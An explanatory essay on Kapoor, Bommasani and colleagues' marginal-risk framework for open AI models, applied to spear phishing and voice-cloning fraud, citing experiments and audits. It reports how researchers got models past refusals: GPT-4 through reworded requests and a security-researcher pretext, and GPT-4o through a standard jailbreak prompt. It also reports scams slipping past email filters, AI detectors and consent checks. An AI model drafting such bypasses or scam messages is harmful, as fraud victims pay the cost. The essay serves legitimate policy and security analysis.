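# Kapoor and Co-authors on Open AI Models, Phishing and Voice-Cloning Scams: The Marginal-Risk Framework

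## The paper and its six-step test for added risk

The marginal-risk framework is a method for judging how much danger an openly released AI model adds to the danger society already faces. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed it on 27 February 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper is about foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks, and in particular those whose weights anyone can obtain. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and change the model.

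Kapoor and co-authors wanted to know how far such releases help people who mean harm. They examined seven ways of doing harm, or misuse vectors, two of which are frauds. Spear phishing is sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person, to make them click, open, reveal or pay something. Voice cloning is producing speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of it, which lets a fraudster pose on the telephone as a relative who needs money.

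Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University were the lead authors in a group of 25 from 16 organisations. Most were academics, but others worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which build or host open models, or at the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla, which promote open software. Several therefore had employers with a stake in openness, though all wrote in their own names. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the final version that July as a position paper, *Position*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024).

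### The dispute over open weights

The argument was five years old by then. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse during the staged release. Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users soon got around its filters and made pornographic pictures of real people. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had meant only for researchers, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain.

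In an executive order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), President Biden credited open weights with substantial benefits to innovation and warned of substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, took on the work and published its questions in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), six days before the paper came out. NTIA asked how the security risks of open models compare with those of closed models and with those of other software and information resources. Kapoor and his co-authors built their test on much the same two comparisons. President Trump's administration rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according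 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then, NTIA had reported that evidence on marginal risk was insufficient to justify restricting weights.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They granted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI so far, and that the models of the day were arguably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. They worried about the next few generations, because a malicious user can remove an open model's safeguards or train it in dangerous new skills, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. They concluded that some highly capable models should not be open, at least at first, and that developers should consider staged release or supervised access instead.

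Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) took the other side in a Stanford policy brief published in December 2023, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. They argued that licensing and liability rules would fall hardest on open developers, who have little control over what users do, and that the evidence of any distinct danger was still weak. Nine of the brief's ten authors also co-wrote the February paper. The brief contains the group's fullest argument about phishing and voice cloning, while the paper contains only a few remarks on each and a grading of one earlier study.

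### What sets open models apart

Kapoor and colleagues define an open model as a foundation model with widely available weights, such as Meta's Llama 2. They draw the line at the weights because a developer that releases them loses exclusive control of the model. The developer need not publish the training data or the code, and may attach conditions, such as a minimum age or a ban on certain uses. Every other model counts as closed. People typically use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, only through its developer's service, and the developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues admit that this two-way split is crude. The earlier brief by Bommasani and colleagues had laid out seven levels of access, from models that never leave the company to models released with weights, data and code and no restrictions on use.

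The authors name five properties that distinguish open models:

- Access is broader. Developers can rarely enforce limits on who downloads the weights, although running a large model still takes skill and computing power.
- Users can customise the model more deeply. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing, and in this way remove the training that made it refuse harmful requests.
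- Users can adapt and run the model on their own machines, so that no data passes to the developer. Hospitals and banks value this for reasons of confidentiality.
- The developer cannot take the model back. Existing copies stay in circulation and users can pass them on.
- The developer cannot, by default, see or moderate what people do with the model.

Some of these differences are matters of degree. OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in January 2024, and researchers had shown that fine-tuning could weaken the safeguards of closed models too. Companies that host open models on their own servers know which models their clients use, and could help a developer watch for abuse. But when somebody runs a downloaded copy at home, the developer has no account to close or logs to check.

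### Added risk, and added to what

The framework takes its name from a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk in the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with two baselines. One is a world with closed models but no open ones, and the other is a world with only pre-existing technology, such as web search.

The choice of baseline can change the answer a good deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that spear phishing costs a country $100 million a year without modern AI, $108 million once criminals can use closed models, and $110 million once they can use open models as well. The increase is $10 million compared with pre-existing technology but only $2 million compared with closed models, because most of the damage would have happened without open models. Attributing the full $10 million to open models would blame them for the effects of AI in general.

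"Marginal" here means "additional", as it does in economics, and a marginal risk can be large or small. Kapoor and co-authors found that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes sexual deepfakes of real people.

Kapoor and co-authors use an example from biology to illustrate a missing baseline. Researchers had shown that an open language model can give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information is on the public internet. Whether the model adds danger therefore depends on what it gives an attacker beyond what a search engine provides. The comparison with closed models needs equal care because their safeguards can fail. An analyst who assumes that those safeguards work will overstate the risk that open release adds.

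### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the added risk from a given type of misuse by adapting threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how, and what might stop them.

The analyst first identifies the threat by naming the vector, describing how the attack would run, and specifying who would carry it out and with what resources. "AI makes phishing worse" is too vague to test. An analyst can examine a more specific threat, such as a fraudster with little technical skill who uses an open model to write personal-looking emails to one company's staff, hoping that somebody opens an infected attachment. A state intelligence service with a trained team is a different threat, even if its emails look the same. Kapoor and co-authors complain that writers on cybersecurity often lump together dangers that need separate analysis.

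The next step is to assess existing risk, which is the harm the vector already does without open models. For phishing, the analyst would want to know how many tailored fraudulent emails people now receive, how often they fall for them and how much they lose.

The next step is to examine existing defences, again without open models. Spam filters stop some phishing emails, browsers warn users about some of the links, and the law punishes some of the senders. The analysis must also assess how well these defences work. When grading other studies, Kapoor and co-authors repeatedly marked them down for mentioning defences without doing so.

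After establishing the existing risk and defences, the analyst can look for evidence of marginal risk. For phishing, this might be a finding that emails written with an open model get past filters, or deceive their readers, more often than emails written by hand or with a closed model. It might also be a finding that one fraudster can now reach many more victims. The authors say an open model may only duplicate what people could do before, or it may raise a problem that existing defences already handle. They put phishing emails in the second group because, they argue, filters catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them. They support this with product pages from Apple, Google and Microsoft, one of them from 2007, rather than tests on AI-written mail. In other cases the model creates a new danger or overwhelms the defences, as when AI-generated images of child abuse threaten to take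 up more police time than is available.

Defenders also adapt, so the analyst has to judge how easy it is to defend against the new risk. An email provider might train its filter on messages written by language models, or use a language model as the filter. If such a fix is cheap and quick, an initial rise in successful phishing may not last.

The last step is to state the uncertainty and assumptions behind the result. Someone who predicts little extra phishing may be assuming that filters will work as well on next year's messages as on this year's, or that criminals will be slow to adopt new tools. Stating the assumption lets a reader who doubts it see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

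### Seven studies, one full set of marks

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the test to earlier research. For each of seven misuse vectors, they picked one study that analysed the vector and discussed openness, even if it did not compare open models with anything. The vectors were spear phishing, voice-cloning scams, cybersecurity, disinformation, biological weapons, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Seger and colleagues wrote the cybersecurity study. A study could address each of the six steps clearly, partly or not at all.

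Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Four got the lowest mark and two the middle mark for evidence of marginal risk, the step on which the whole subtraction depends. Micah Musser's cost analysis of influence operations is one example. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not examine whether the propaganda works or what it costs to spread. Kapoor and his co-authors think spreading it probably costs far more than writing it.

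The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by David Thiel and colleagues. They measured the existing problem and found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also reviewed the legal and technical defences, traced most of the computer-generated material to the Stable Diffusion family of open models, and discussed how people had disabled its watermarking.

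Kapoor and co-authors say more than once that an incomplete study is not necessarily a flawed one. They claim that such a study does not, on its own, show that open models increase the risk to society. The size of the risk remains an open question, and in the brief Bommasani and colleagues had likewise warned against reading weak evidence as proof that open models are harmless. The sample is also small. With one study per vector, chosen by the people doing the grading, it can show that a particular well-known study lacks a comparison, but not that nobody had made one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the complaint. Written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, it recommends the same comparison with existing tools and closed models, and says that most evaluations still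 fail to make it systematically.

Kapoor and co-authors worked through all six steps for only two cases, NCII and automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find exploitable flaws in other software. They judged the marginal risk low for vulnerability detection because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They made that judgement in the time of Llama 2 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models have since become far more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Kapoor and co-authors had expected the answer to change as models and defences changed, so their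 low rating from 2024 cannot simply be applied to today's models.

### What the test leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues do not present the framework as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. They argue separately that open models spread the power to decide what behaviour is acceptable, help innovation and science, make scrutiny easier and reduce market concentration, though they concede that nobody has properly measured the economic gains. The six steps do not weigh these benefits against marginal risk or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, so two people could agree on how much phishing an open model would add and still disagree about releasing it.

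The test also misses harms that nobody foresees, because an analyst has to name a threat before assessing it. Kapoor and co-authors consider only deliberate misuse, and they set aside scenarios in which AI systems take control from humans, which they regard as speculative.

Their remaining reservation is that an analysis may show that another company is best placed to stop a harm, but that company may do nothing. To reduce NCII, for instance, the developers of open image models would have to work with social media platforms and with the sites that distribute customised versions of their models, and the framework gives none of them a reason to cooperate.

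## Spear phishing: is writing the message what holds scammers back?

For spear phishing, Kapoor and colleagues graded *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), by Julian Hazell, a researcher at Oxford. Hazell tested how much of the work in a tailored email scam a language model could do.

### Hazell's emails to Parliament

Hazell chose British members of Parliament as his targets. He had GPT-4 write a short program to collect the Wikipedia page of every member elected in 2019, and had GPT-3.5 turn each page into a biography. The models then wrote a separate email for each of more than 600 members. In a typical email, a supposed constituent praises the member's record and asks them to open an attached report.

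OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse a plain request for a phishing email. Hazell got around this by asking the model what makes such emails effective, then putting its answers, such as personal detail and an authoritative sender, into a new request. He also posed as a security researcher to get it to write a basic macro (a small program inside a Word document) that downloads and runs a malicious file.

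Writing an email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models. Hazell estimated that generating 1,000 emails with Anthropic's Claude would cost $10 and take less than two hours. The price has stayed trivial. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports 0.2 to 0.4 cents an email, although its listed prices and average message length for GPT-4 imply slightly more than one cent.

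Hazell sent none of the emails, so he had no data on whether they would arrive or fool anyone. He tried one open model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. He thought its email was about as good as GPT-3.5's, but its output was more erratic and was not as good as GPT-4's.

He proposed two remedies, structured access (offering a model only as a closed service) and using language models to check incoming mail. He saw that open release would weaken structured access. Even so, he advised policymakers not to rush into regulating open models, since there was little evidence that these models could cause significant harm through large-scale cybercrime.

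Kapoor and co-authors gave the study full marks on only one of their six steps:

| Step | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear | Hazell describes low-skilled scammers who leave the writing to a model. |
| Existing risk | Partial | He gives examples of successful phishing but does not assess its overall harm. |
| Existing defences | Absent | He mentions some, but hardly examines how well email services and operating systems stop phishing. |
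| Evidence of marginal risk | Absent | He does not examine how open models could help scammers past those defences. |
| Ease of defence | Partial | He discusses AI-based filters and governance, but not how robust current defences are or whether they need additions. |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | He does not examine what he takes for granted, for instance that existing defences will fail. |

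The low marks describe Hazell's study accurately, since he measured only the cost of producing the text. But he never claimed to have measured what open models add, so the marks are mainly a criticism of people who cite him for that. Bommasani and colleagues came close to doing so in their policy brief, which links to his study as one of several claiming that open models are "more likely to generate" harmful material, including spear-phishing emails. Hazell had found the open model somewhat worse than GPT-4 at writing such emails.

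### The bottleneck argument

Kapoor and his colleagues had their own reasons for doubting that open models make phishing much worse. Bommasani and colleagues set out most of them in the brief. Two of its authors added to them in an essay of March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

- The text of a phishing email is usually harmless in itself. It might tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to open a file.
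- The danger lies in the malware attached to the email or the web page behind its link.
- Filters keep many of these emails from arriving, and browsers and operating systems block much of the malware in the rest.
- Cheaper or better text therefore adds little harm.
- Closed models cannot reliably refuse to write the text anyway. The model receives a request for an email but not the attachment or the web page, so it has no way to tell phishing from marketing.

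The argument covers both of the framework's baselines, but it uses a different premise for each, so one half can fail without the other. If making messages easier to write adds little harm, language models of any kind add little to the risk that existed before them. Open models also add little to the risk from closed ones if closed models cannot refuse to write phishing messages.

A bottleneck is the step that limits how much harm an attacker can do, so easing other steps changes little. Bommasani and colleagues say outright that the key bottleneck for disinformation is dissemination, meaning getting the material in front of people. They are more cautious about phishing, where they say the bottleneck is "not always the text of emails but downstream safeguards", meaning the protections a message meets after it is written. "Not always" allows that writing the message may still hold scammers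 back in some frauds.

In a hypothetical campaign, a scammer sends 10,000 messages. Filters let 10% through, 10% of the people who receive one act on it, and 5% of those attempts get past later checks, such as browser warnings and bank controls.

10,000 × 10% × 10% × 5% = 5 victims

Now a language model lets the scammer send 100,000 messages. If nothing else changes, there are 50 victims. The filters would have to let through 1% of messages instead of 10% to keep the number of victims at 5.

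Even strict safeguards therefore won't make easily produced text harmless unless they tighten as the volume of messages grows, or scammers run short of something else, such as bank accounts to receive the money. Filters may well tighten, because a larger mailing generates more complaints to train them on. Bommasani and colleagues show that safeguards exist but give no evidence on how those safeguards respond to volume.

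### The labour of tailoring

Bulk phishing took little effort long before language models, since a scammer could send one text to a million people, but tailored phishing required somebody to research each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured the difference and tested the resulting messages on people.

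They recruited 101 participants, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They assigned the participants at random to four groups. One group received an ordinary scam email, and another an email that human experts had written. For the other two, a tool built on GPT-4o searched the web for each participant and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personal email from what it found, with a human checking and correcting the work in one of the groups. The researchers counted how many people clicked the link:

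| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the small differences among the three better emails aren't meaningful, but the gap between those three and the ordinary scam email is too large to dismiss as chance.

The researchers took 34 minutes per target to do the same research and writing by hand for four people, while the automated version cost about four cents per target. At those rates, tailoring the 10,000 messages in the invented example would cost $400 with the tool, but by hand it would take one person nearly three years of full-time work, which few criminals would do. Hazell had concluded from earlier work on the economics of cybercrime that scammers who must put a lot of labour into each target have to concentrate on the rich and powerful,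 and that ordinary people become worth targeting when less labour is needed.

The human experts in the experiment wrote a single email, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to their whole group. It did as well as the emails that the AI tailored to each person, which supports the sceptics. Heiding and colleagues plausibly expect that a shared text would fail with a larger and more varied group, but they did not test this. When a scammer's targets have a lot in common, one well-written template may be enough, and a person can write that in an afternoon.

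### Getting past the filters

The experiment cannot show how many AI-written emails would reach an inbox, because the researchers sent theirs in batches of ten to avoid spam filters and made sure that the ordinary scam email would arrive. Their work on the ordinary email does show that editing can get a blocked message past filters. They began with spam from their own inboxes, which many email programs blocked, often because people had already reported its text or links. They then reworded it little by little until every program they tried accepted it.

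Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, argue that language models make this kind of editing free. A scammer can produce thousands of differently worded emails, and a filter that looks for known text will recognise none of them. However, those emails may all lead to the same web page. Narayanan and Kapoor name blacklists of web addresses, alongside email scanners, as the best defence against phishing, whoever writes it. To get past a blacklist, the scammer needs new addresses as well as new wording, which is why Heiding and Lermen suggest identity checks on people who buy web addresses.

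Defenders can use language models too. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 381 emails for suspicion, and it caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails without flagging any of the 18 genuine ones. But with only 18 genuine emails, a filter that wrongly flagged one in ten, which would make it useless in an office, would still have a 15% chance of flagging none. Scammers can also run their drafts past the same model and revise them until it no longer flags them, as Heiding and Lermen point out. Kapoor and co-authors were right that Hazell left out the defences, but the evidence for their own confidence in filters is not strong either.

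### Frauds made only of words

Some frauds need no malware, only a victim who replies and eventually pays. In romance-baiting, an extreme case, scammers spend weeks building affection or friendship by text message and then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run much of this business from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers type the messages.

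Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking, and five scam victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. A worker reported that a copy of a fake investment website cost little more than $200. Conversation is the main labour in this business, and the syndicates have to house, guard and hide the people who do it.

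The researchers then tested whether a model could do that work. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a person and with a language model that imitated human texting habits, believing both were human. They trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the person's. The study was small and its volunteers lost no money, but the model outperformed the human operators, and it would only need to match them to replace them.

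The usual safeguards can do little against romance baiting. Scammers move promising targets to encrypted apps, where the platform on which they met can't see the messages. Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-baiting conversations through three content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which detected none of them, probably because each message reads as ordinary kindness. This confirms Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that the text is harmless in itself, but it doesn't show that making the text cheaper to produce adds little harm, because in this fraud the harmless messages persuade the victim to pay.

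Later checks can still help. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's 2025 study told them that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

### Refusing a message and watching an account

Narayanan and Kapoor say "phishing emails are just regular emails", and that a model can avoid writing them only by refusing to write any emails. Hazell had made much the same point about marketing. In the 2024 experiment, most models refused to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" instead got past the refusal in most cases.

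Heiding and Lermen tested refusals more systematically in 2025, with 40 requests to each of six models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 helped least. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four categories tested. DeepSeek's and Meta's models were open, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 were closed, so a scammer refused by one closed service could have used another. Many of the requests also stated their fraudulent purpose, which a sensible scammer would hide, so the results show which models refuse openly fraudulent requests.

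The same authors sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, of whom 12 clicked a link. Among the open models, 8 of the 91 emails from Meta's models succeeded and none of DeepSeek's 40 did, so open models had both the highest success rate and one of the lowest. Among the closed models, 3 of Grok's 83 emails succeeded, 1 of Claude's 22 and none of GPT's 33. The numbers are small and the emails used different templates. The results are not evidence that openness makes a model's emails more or less persuasive.

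Cullen O'Keefe, research director at LawAI, an institute for law and AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on 2 May 2024 in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with much of their essay but argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. They disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted that models should refuse to produce some things, such as child sexual abuse material, and that training models to refuse has some use. For phishing, refusals seem to deter careless scammers and delay others.

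Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a closed service has another advantage, which is that the company can review everything an account has done rather than judge each message alone. One request for a friendly email reveals nothing, but several hundred, each to a different stranger and each with an urgent link, form a pattern. Investigators can also trace a fraud back to the account, and the prospect of suspension or prosecution may put some scammers off. Romance-baiting seems especially exposed to this kind of monitoring, because a worker in a compound may keep up dozens of courtships at once, and an account doing that would not look like ordinary personal use.

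*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) goes further and proposes that services verify who their users are, for instance through their employer or an identity check. Its reasoning is that a service cannot tell what a request is for from the request alone, and users can invent any context. Somebody who runs an open model at home avoids both the monitoring and the identity check. Narayanan and Kapoor favour requiring every company that hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

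So even if closed models cannot refuse, open models may still add to the risk. How much they add depends on how many scammers the closed services catch, and in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable evidence on that because the companies published so little. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has since reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks. This shows that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses or how many of those it catches carry on with an open model.

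### What criminals use

Criminals certainly use language models. Gressel and colleagues report that scam organisations have already deployed them widely, and Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding and Lermen documented people whom gangs had abducted and forced to use the models on victims. It is much harder to establish how much of all phishing this accounts for. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from 274,681 in the same quarter of 2020. But that count does not separate AI-written messages from the rest, and ChatGPT appeared more than two years into the period. Hazell cited a rise closer to ChatGPT's release. The security company Darktrace saw novel email attacks among its customers increase by 135% in early 2023 and attributed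 this to chatbots. The timing is only weak evidence that chatbots caused the increase, and Darktrace sells protection against such attacks.

Risk modellers have tried to estimate the effect instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out attack scenarios, including phishing, and calculates the expected harm with and without AI. Kapoor and co-authors asked for this kind of comparison, but the 2025 paper makes it only against older technology. The result is the added risk from AI in general, and it cannot be divided between open and closed models.

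The experiments leave the same gap. The AI-written emails that Heiding and colleagues sent to participants all came from a closed model. They tried the open Llama 3.1 and had it write messages for the detection test, but sent none of those messages to people. They noted that a scammer could fine-tune an open model for phishing, but did not try it themselves. Open models now trail the best closed ones by months, so a scammer can probably download one that writes as well as the closed models of 2024. If so, writing quality is no longer a reason to prefer a closed service.

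The evidence on whether criminals choose open or closed models is skewed toward closed ones. OpenAI can find scammers among its own customers, and each network it reports adds to the record of criminals using closed models. A gang that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no such record, and investigators learn of it only if someone talks or the police seize the machines.

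## Voice cloning and deepfakes: what a closed service can refuse or trace

To clone a voice, a user has to supply a recording of the person they want to imitate. A closed service can therefore ask for proof that this person agreed, but there is nothing comparable to check when a model writes an email. Bommasani and colleagues saw an advantage for closed models in voice cloning but mentioned none in their remarks on phishing.

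### What the brief conceded

A scammer can clone the voice of a victim's friend or relative from a few seconds of audio, taken for instance from a social media account. Bommasani and colleagues thought it unclear whether scam calls in a cloned voice worked better than traditional scams or were easier to carry out on a large scale. They noted that people already report tens of thousands of traditional scams a year to the US Federal Trade Commission.

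Kapoor and co-authors also thought it was unclear whether closed developers could prevent voice-cloning scam calls. But a closed service can require users to sign up with a credit card and can trace audio back to the user who made it. They thought this gave closed services "a measure of deterrence".

The bottleneck argument about phishing is weaker for voice cloning. A phone call in a cloned voice contains no malware to block and doesn't pass through an email filter, so the remaining defenses are the victim's own suspicion and any check the bank makes before it sends the money. Refusal also looks more practical than it is for phishing, because a service that asks for the speaker's consent doesn't have to guess what the user wants the voice for.

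Tracing requires a copy of the audio. A company can compare a voicemail with its records, but a parent who answered a live call may have only a phone number to give investigators, and the caller may have faked it.

### The 2019 paper and its marks

For voice cloning, Kapoor and colleagues graded a study that was already more than four years old, Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019). Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted to help researchers decide how to release work that others could misuse to fake audio, video, images or text, but they recommended no particular release policy. They used voice cloning as their worked example of how a new capability leads to lasting harm.

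In Ovadya and Whittlestone's account, criminals must first learn of the capability and believe in it, and a scammer may have to persuade a boss that it is worth the cost. They must then be able to use it, which depends on whether they need an expert or only a ready-made program, whether they can rebuild the system from published papers and code, and whether they can remove a consent check or a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies audio as synthetic). It also helps them if cloning fits into an existing phone-scam business and if callers can easily fake a relative's number, as they could in the United States. Criminals will drop the scam if it isn't profitable. Ovadya and Whittlestone called the process an "access ratchet" because wider access to a technology is generally impossible to undo.

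Kapoor and co-authors gave the paper full marks for describing the threat and stating its assumptions, and partial marks on the other four steps. The paper mentions financial crimes but hardly assesses how much harm voice scams were doing. It describes precautions at two companies without examining how well they worked, and lists ways to release research more safely without thoroughly assessing how much they would help. On marginal risk, it discusses how openness makes a system easier to copy and modify, but does little to compare open models directly with closed models or other technology.

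Ovadya and Whittlestone's marks are higher than Hazell's, although Hazell built and priced something and they measured nothing. A study earns marks for covering a step, so a wide-ranging discussion can score higher than an experiment. The marks are therefore a weak guide to how strong the evidence on voice cloning was.

### Consent checks in practice

A consent check can deter misuse only if services use it. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, audited six commercial voice-cloning services and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*).

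The testers cloned a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI asked for a live recording instead of an uploaded file, but NBC Miami reported that the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer.

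Descript made users record a specific statement of consent. NBC Miami called this somewhat effective because a fraudster would have to fake the statement with another cloning service, while IT Brew reported that Consumer Reports considered it easy to bypass. Both can be true, because a fraudster could turn to one of four other services that would clone a voice for anybody who ticked a box. Ovadya and Whittlestone had already described a similar check in 2019 at the company Lyrebird, which made users speak particular phrases.

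Thomas Claburn of The Register reported that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts without a credit card for anyone who gave a name and an email address. Three of the six services therefore asked for neither proof of consent nor a card. They might still trace audio to an account, but that could lead only to a throwaway email address.

The audit tested how easily a newcomer could clone a voice, but not how often the companies catch fraudsters afterwards. The companies may also have tightened their checks since March 2025.

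A well-known case from January 2024 is also evidence against relying on closed services to refuse misuse. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of NTIA's report on open models, says that the audio came from a proprietary voice-cloning model. The aim was political rather than financial, but a service that wanted to block famous voices would have found few easier to recognise. NTIA does not explain how anyone identified the model, so its account offers no evidence on how well tracing works.

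Closed services with lax checks reduce the marginal risk of open models. An open model adds little for a fraudster who can already clone a voice on a commercial service by ticking a box and giving an email address. It would add more if commercial services introduced proper checks, because fraudsters could use it to avoid those checks.

### Running the scam without a service

Someone who runs an open voice model at home faces no consent check. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that tracing AI-generated content to its creator is especially hard when the model is open, and that skilled users can remove watermarks. Kapoor and Bommasani were both in that report's writing group.

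Computing power is unlikely to stop such a person. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much of it several kinds of AI-assisted attack would need, including a fully automated voice scam. Puri, a researcher at RAND, broke the call into a loop of three tasks:

- A speech-recognition model turns between two and ten seconds of the victim's speech into text.
- A language model writes a short reply.
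- A speech model reads the reply aloud.

The loop has to finish within a second or two to pass for conversation. Puri measured the work using small, openly available models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip that US export controls did not cover. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every attack in the study, and somebody could buy them on eBay for thousands of dollars. Puri had already raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work the calculation might have missed.

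The estimate covers an automated caller but leaves out the computing needed to tune the speech model to the voice of a particular person, such as a victim's daughter, because not every scam requires it. Puri also assumed that language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (weights) could carry on the phone conversation, and conceded that this was not fully proven.

Evidence on how convincing open voice models sound comes from older models. Puri cites a 2024 experiment by Warren and colleagues in which listeners recognised synthetic speech only about 60% of the time. The recordings came from a collection published in 2021 and were made with small open models such as MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters. Speech from newer open models is probably harder to recognise, but the experiment did not test it.

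### Whether the clones work

Barrington and colleagues tested clones made with commercial tools from a few seconds of audio. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) reports that listeners identified a cloned voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time, but judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. Someone can find a voice slightly artificial and still think it sounds like their sister. The 80% figure matters more to a fraudster, at least while most people who answer the phone aren't wondering whether the caller is a machine.

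The similar detection rates for commercial clones and clones from small open models do not show that the two kinds are equally good, because the recordings and listeners differed. The results also do not show whether cloning makes scams more effective, a question Bommasani and colleagues had raised. To answer it, researchers would have to compare a clone with a human impostor who cries, keeps the call short and blames a bad line.

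Their other doubt was about scale. Telephone fraud takes labour, because somebody has to make each call and keep the victim talking. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tried to automate it with OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. Their program could hold a spoken conversation and operate a web browser, so it could ask a victim for a password and log in while the call was still going on. The researchers played the victims themselves and ran each of five scams five times on real websites and apps. Times and costs are averages for the successful calls:

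| Scam | Successes | Length of call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 of 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 of 5 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 of 5 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Posing as the tax authority to obtain a gift card | 1 of 5 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 of 5 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |

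Overall, 36% of the calls succeeded. Many calls failed because of transcription errors, such as a misheard password, and better speech recognition would prevent some of these failures. The bank transfer took 26 actions, including entering a security code that the caller had asked the victim to read out.

The experiment tested whether the program could carry out the scam, but not whether it could win anyone's trust. The researchers played gullible victims who handed over their details, and the program did not imitate anyone they knew. A real target would often hang up. At these prices, though, a scammer could afford many failed calls, since an automated caller earns no wages and can run day and night.

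GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle passwords, but Fang and colleagues got around this with a standard prompt for bypassing safeguards. OpenAI could still have noticed an account that kept asking strangers for security codes. An open model would have escaped that scrutiny, but Fang and colleagues did not try one. Puri calculated what an open model would need but did not have one complete a scam. Today's best open models could probably do what GPT-4o did in 2024.

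### What the FBI counted

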